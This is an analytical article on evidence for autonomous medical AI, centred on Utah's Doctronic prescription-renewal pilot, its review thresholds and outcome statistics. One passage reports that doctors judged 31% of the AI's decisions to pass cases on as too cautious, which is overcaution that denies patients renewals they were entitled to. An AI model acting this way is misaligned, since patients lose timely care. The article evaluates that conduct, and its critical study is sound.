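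Results in ordinary use were similar. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Breton and Kovatchev (2021), who helped to develop the algorithm, examined data from 9,010 people, whose median time in range rose from 64% to 74%. The study had no comparison group, but the randomised trial makes it much more plausible that the system caused the improvement.

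Some failures have nothing to do with the algorithm's decisions. In 2024 Tandem, which makes the pump, recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. This drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down and stop delivering insulin. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the agency, which publishes the reports. But many events go unreported, and the database does not show how many people were using each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports.

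### An eye diagnosis without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a screening program called IDx-DR in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Staff at ten primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes. The program then classified each person as needing either referral to a specialist or another screening in a year.

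In a trial of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, researchers compared its results with those of expert readers who had more detailed images. The program correctly identified 87% of people with more than mild disease and 91% of those without it. If 240 of every 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, roughly the share in the trial, the program will miss about 31 of them and unnecessarily refer about 70 people without it. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, had founded the company that made the program, but a separate centre graded the comparison images, and the researchers had set the required accuracy in advance. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised.

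One program's success doesn't mean its competitors will perform as well. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (2021), Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven screening algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans. The share of referable cases each algorithm caught ranged from 51% to 86%. The paper did not reveal which company made each algorithm, so a clinic could not use it to avoid the worst one.

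AI screening can still help because many patients never see an eye doctor. In a trial with 164 young people, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) offered half of them an AI examination during their diabetes appointment and referred the others to a specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. The trial did not measure whether anyone kept more of their sight, which would take years.

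### Better notes in Kenya

A language model that advises on any patient who walks in has a much harder task. In 2025 Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, and OpenAI reported on a program that read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the program. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients said they felt no better when their clinicians had the program, compared with 4.3% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

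*Nature Medicine* has since published the randomised trial from Kenyan primary care that Ranji cited, in which a language-model aid improved clinicians' notes but did not reduce treatment failure, possibly because many illnesses seen in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Since clinicians made the final decisions, the trial doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

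In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system help renew prescriptions with the aim of eventually doing so without a doctor's prior approval. The system comes from Doctronic, a New York start-up. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees AI experiments, agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for a year. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but was signed by both sides in October 2025.

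A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the photo with records of dispensed prescriptions from Surescripts, a national network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the price at $4 per renewal.

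The list of about 190 drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control, vitamins and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances and injections.

Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. Its AI and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, so this was weak evidence about renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

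### Who checks the AI, and for how long?

Published accounts disagree about how quickly doctors will reduce their review of the AI's prescription renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors check every case in the first phase, 10% in the second and random samples in the third. The signed agreement is stricter, requiring doctors to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives it, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives it. After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

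Accounts also differ on whether the first 250 cases are a total or apply to each type of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medications. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the state uses those as the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250.

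The new groups improve on the old rule, under which renewals of allergy tablets and vitamins could have counted towards letting the AI renew blood thinners on its own. They may still be too broad, because the class that contains blood thinners also contains aspirin.

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, so a doctor was approving every renewal. The pilot's initial term ran until October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to extend it.

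### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review its recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. For 97% of the recommendations, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered.

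The 97% figure overstates agreement because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If a second doctor had reviewed every case and objected to 9% of the recommendations, as the first did, both doctors would have objected to 3% and only one of them to another 12%. Both would have approved only 85%.

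The AI was less accurate when it decided to pass on a case. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and considered the other 31% too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as welcoming overcaution in a new system.

Together, these figures mean that for every 1,000 requests, doctors agreed with about 655 of the AI's recommendations to renew and 193 of its decisions to pass the case on, or 85% in all. If "too cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, a program that renewed everything would have matched the doctors about 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI does better than that, but most of its agreement with doctors is due to most renewals being fine.

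Both news reports give only percentages, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 200 requests, the 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 95%. With 1,000 requests, it would be 89% to 93%.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been honest, but they knew what the AI had recommended, and people often accept a machine's answer without checking it fully. The state has started an independent review. The state could learn most from it by having outside doctors judge each request before they see the AI's answer.

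### Why agreement is not a patient outcome

A doctor who reviews a prescription renewal mostly sees the information the AI has collected. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner has noticed black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, but doesn't mention them. The AI recommends renewal, the doctor agrees, and the case counts as a success because they agreed, even if the patient later goes to hospital.

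A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong, because doctors themselves differ on how much information they want before renewing a drug. To find out who was right, someone would have to follow the patients and compare their outcomes.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". It doesn't clearly require the company to contact every patient after a renewal. A hospital that treats a bleeding patient may not know that an AI renewed her prescription, let alone tell Doctronic.

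After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where Doctronic's AI and doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team deliberately attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

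The clean safety record also reflects the work of both the AI and its reviewers, because a doctor approved every renewal. It can't show how many patients the AI would have harmed without review, just as the record of a self-driving car with a test driver can't show how often the car would have crashed without one.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for years.

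The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician can consider whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's AI also asks about side effects, but it can't examine the rash.

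The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because several medical professionals had vetted the plan and a doctor was approving every renewal. They offered to review the data with the board.

This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not address the board's main concern, renewals without a doctor's approval. Despite the refusal, the board may have influenced the state, which later set up a working group with it, tightened the rule on the first 250 cases and removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Flecainide treats an irregular heartbeat but can also cause a dangerous one.

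### The case from missed treatment

Keeping the existing system also harms people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI could renew a prescription in minutes.

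The number of deaths that easier renewals could prevent is much smaller than 125,000. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. That would be 37,500 deaths if the percentage applied to deaths. But his 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a $4 renewal won't make the medicine cheaper. Other patients forget their tablets or dislike the side effects. The benefit could still be large, but the pilot would have to measure it.

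The office is more convincing when it points out that doctors now often approve renewals from a queue with little review. Utah also already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's permission. It is therefore fair to compare AI renewals with these hurried ones, and sometimes with no treatment at all, rather than with a careful appointment.

The memorandum also acknowledges the main weakness in this argument. A pharmacist can see the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, but the AI can do neither. It also works in long-term care, where past test results and notes matter most. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient received but not whether her kidneys have begun to fail.

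The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to full medical records. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve them or arrange a free remote appointment, and let patients decline both. It reasoned that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. This reasoning is hard to accept because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and metformin, a diabetes drug. The memorandum itself describes thyroid tests and, for metformin, kidney tests as useful information, and it includes a proposal to require a blood test for one blood pressure drug on the list.

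Its other proposals are more cautious. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that said it could not be held liable for malpractice. The state now requires companies in the programme to carry insurance or set aside money for harm caused by their AI.

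### Acne, refills and physiotherapy

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes them:

- Nolla Health's app diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels.
- August AI's app renews existing prescriptions for adults whose condition is stable.
- Expect Fitness's platform plans exercises for women with pelvic floor problems, which physiotherapists review at first.

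Nolla goes further than Doctronic because its AI can start a treatment. Patients fill in a questionnaire and photograph their face from five angles. The app scores the acne and chooses from a short list of treatments. It must turn away some patients, including those who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. The company says that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have none, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*.

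Two doctors review each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, doctors review every prescription after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they check a sample of at least 10% of cases, according to Holland & Knight. To advance to the next stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time. It must also never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that makes a patient ineligible. Nolla must report any harm to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

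Acne is a sensible place to start because the drugs go on the skin, mistakes are usually reversible, and patients can see whether the treatment is working. Doctronic's agreement, by contrast, lists what the company must measure but sets no minimum results.

### What the thresholds can show

If no one is seriously harmed during these trial periods, the rule of three gives the highest rate of serious harm consistent with the results at 95% confidence. The table uses Doctronic's original phases.

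| Point reached without serious harm | Patients | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of advance review | 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| Doctronic, end of advance review | 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| Nolla, end of full review | 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| Doctronic, end of full review | 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |

These limits may be good enough for acne cream, since there are other reasons to think that serious harm is very rare, but they are not good enough for blood thinners. If 100,000 people renewed such drugs through the AI, a 1.2% rate of serious harm would mean 1,200 people harmed.

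The limits also assume that the company learns about every serious harm. If it hears of only one in five, 250 patients without a report would not rule out a serious harm rate as high as 6%.

Nolla's 95% mark is a reasonable test of agreement. If doctors agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate is probably between 89% and 98%. An AI with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would fail about 8% of the time.

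The rule about hard stops is a much weaker test than it sounds, because only patients who should trigger a stop count towards it. If five of the first 100 patients are ineligible and the AI catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. If it catches all 25 ineligible patients among the first 500, it could still be missing up to about 11%. Nolla could test the AI more quickly with several hundred invented patients, some of whom mention a pregnancy only in passing.

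### Will the AI's job keep growing?

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep" in a JAMA Health Forum commentary. She argued that once customers have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without facing the original level of scrutiny. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises the March commentary, also noted that there were no plans for independent evaluation or publication of Doctronic's own results. Utah has since taken steps to address both gaps.

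Mello's warning still looks reasonable. After doctors called some of the AI's decisions too cautious, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might help patients, but it would make the earlier agreement figures less relevant, because a less cautious AI will approve some cases that it used to pass on. Pavelle hopes to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss later.

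Widening permission can be justified. Regulators let twin-engine airliners fly farther from an airport after counting engine shutdowns, which were frequent enough to provide evidence of reliability. Utah would need comparable evidence for each new group of drugs, and an improved approval rate would not be enough.

### What the FDA has and hasn't done

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so the FDA still has authority over medical devices, which can include software. It authorised both the insulin system and the eye-screening program before their makers could sell them. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for its advice. Software that makes the decision itself does not obviously qualify.

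The FDA has said that it has not authorised any AI chatbot but intends to take a restrained approach, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. Its report summarised an Associated Press story that ABC News also ran, as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Neither Utah's permission nor the FDA's restraint means that the agency has found these systems safe or given up its power to step in.

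Federal officials may start paying for autonomous AI before they decide how to supervise it. In July 2026 Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, proposed a new payment category for software that provides a medical service, including AI that reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that paying for each use could encourage more use without improving health, because each extra run of the software costs almost nothing.

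### What a usable record would need

Utah already collects much of the exposure data by requiring Doctronic to report each month how many prescription renewals its AI accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed with it. The state could publish these counts for each group of drugs, since outsiders can learn little from a percentage without the number of cases.

Follow-up is harder, because someone has to find out what happened to the patients, including those who never complained. The company or the state could contact all patients 90 days after a renewal and, with their consent, check their hospital and pharmacy records. Follow-up should also include patients the AI refused to help, because some may have stopped taking a drug they needed.

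Researchers would then need a human benchmark, ideally from a trial that randomly assigned willing patients to the AI or to ordinary renewal. Suppose serious harm follows one in 1,000 ordinary renewals and two in 1,000 AI renewals. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than Doctronic's first two phases were to include, but it could be feasible if several states used the same definitions. Differences in how many patients keep taking their medicine would show up much sooner.

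The record would also have to show which version of the AI handled each case. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and says it will log every decision. If researchers can't match each decision to the version that made it, they may credit a new version with an old one's results.

Random checks alone will miss rare mistakes. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and one in 200 is inappropriate, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of containing none of the five bad ones. Reviewers could find more mistakes by checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer renewals of vitamins.

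Finally, people who don't work for the company should choose the cases and judge them. Utah seems to have accepted this. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, the August AI pilot adds outside evaluators, better access to medical records and a formula for deciding which prescriptions are too risky. Its first results will be more informative than Doctronic's if the evaluators are free to publish them.
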